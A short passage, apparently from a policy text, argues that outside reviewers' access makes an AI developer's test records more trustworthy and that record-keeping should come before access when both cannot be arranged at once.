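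Access also makes the developer's records more trustworthy. Without it, an outsider checking the test register against the computers' logs would have to rely on whichever logs the developer sent. A company that cannot arrange access and record-keeping at the same time should start with the records, because it can invite reviewers next year, but this year's tests have to be recorded as they happen.
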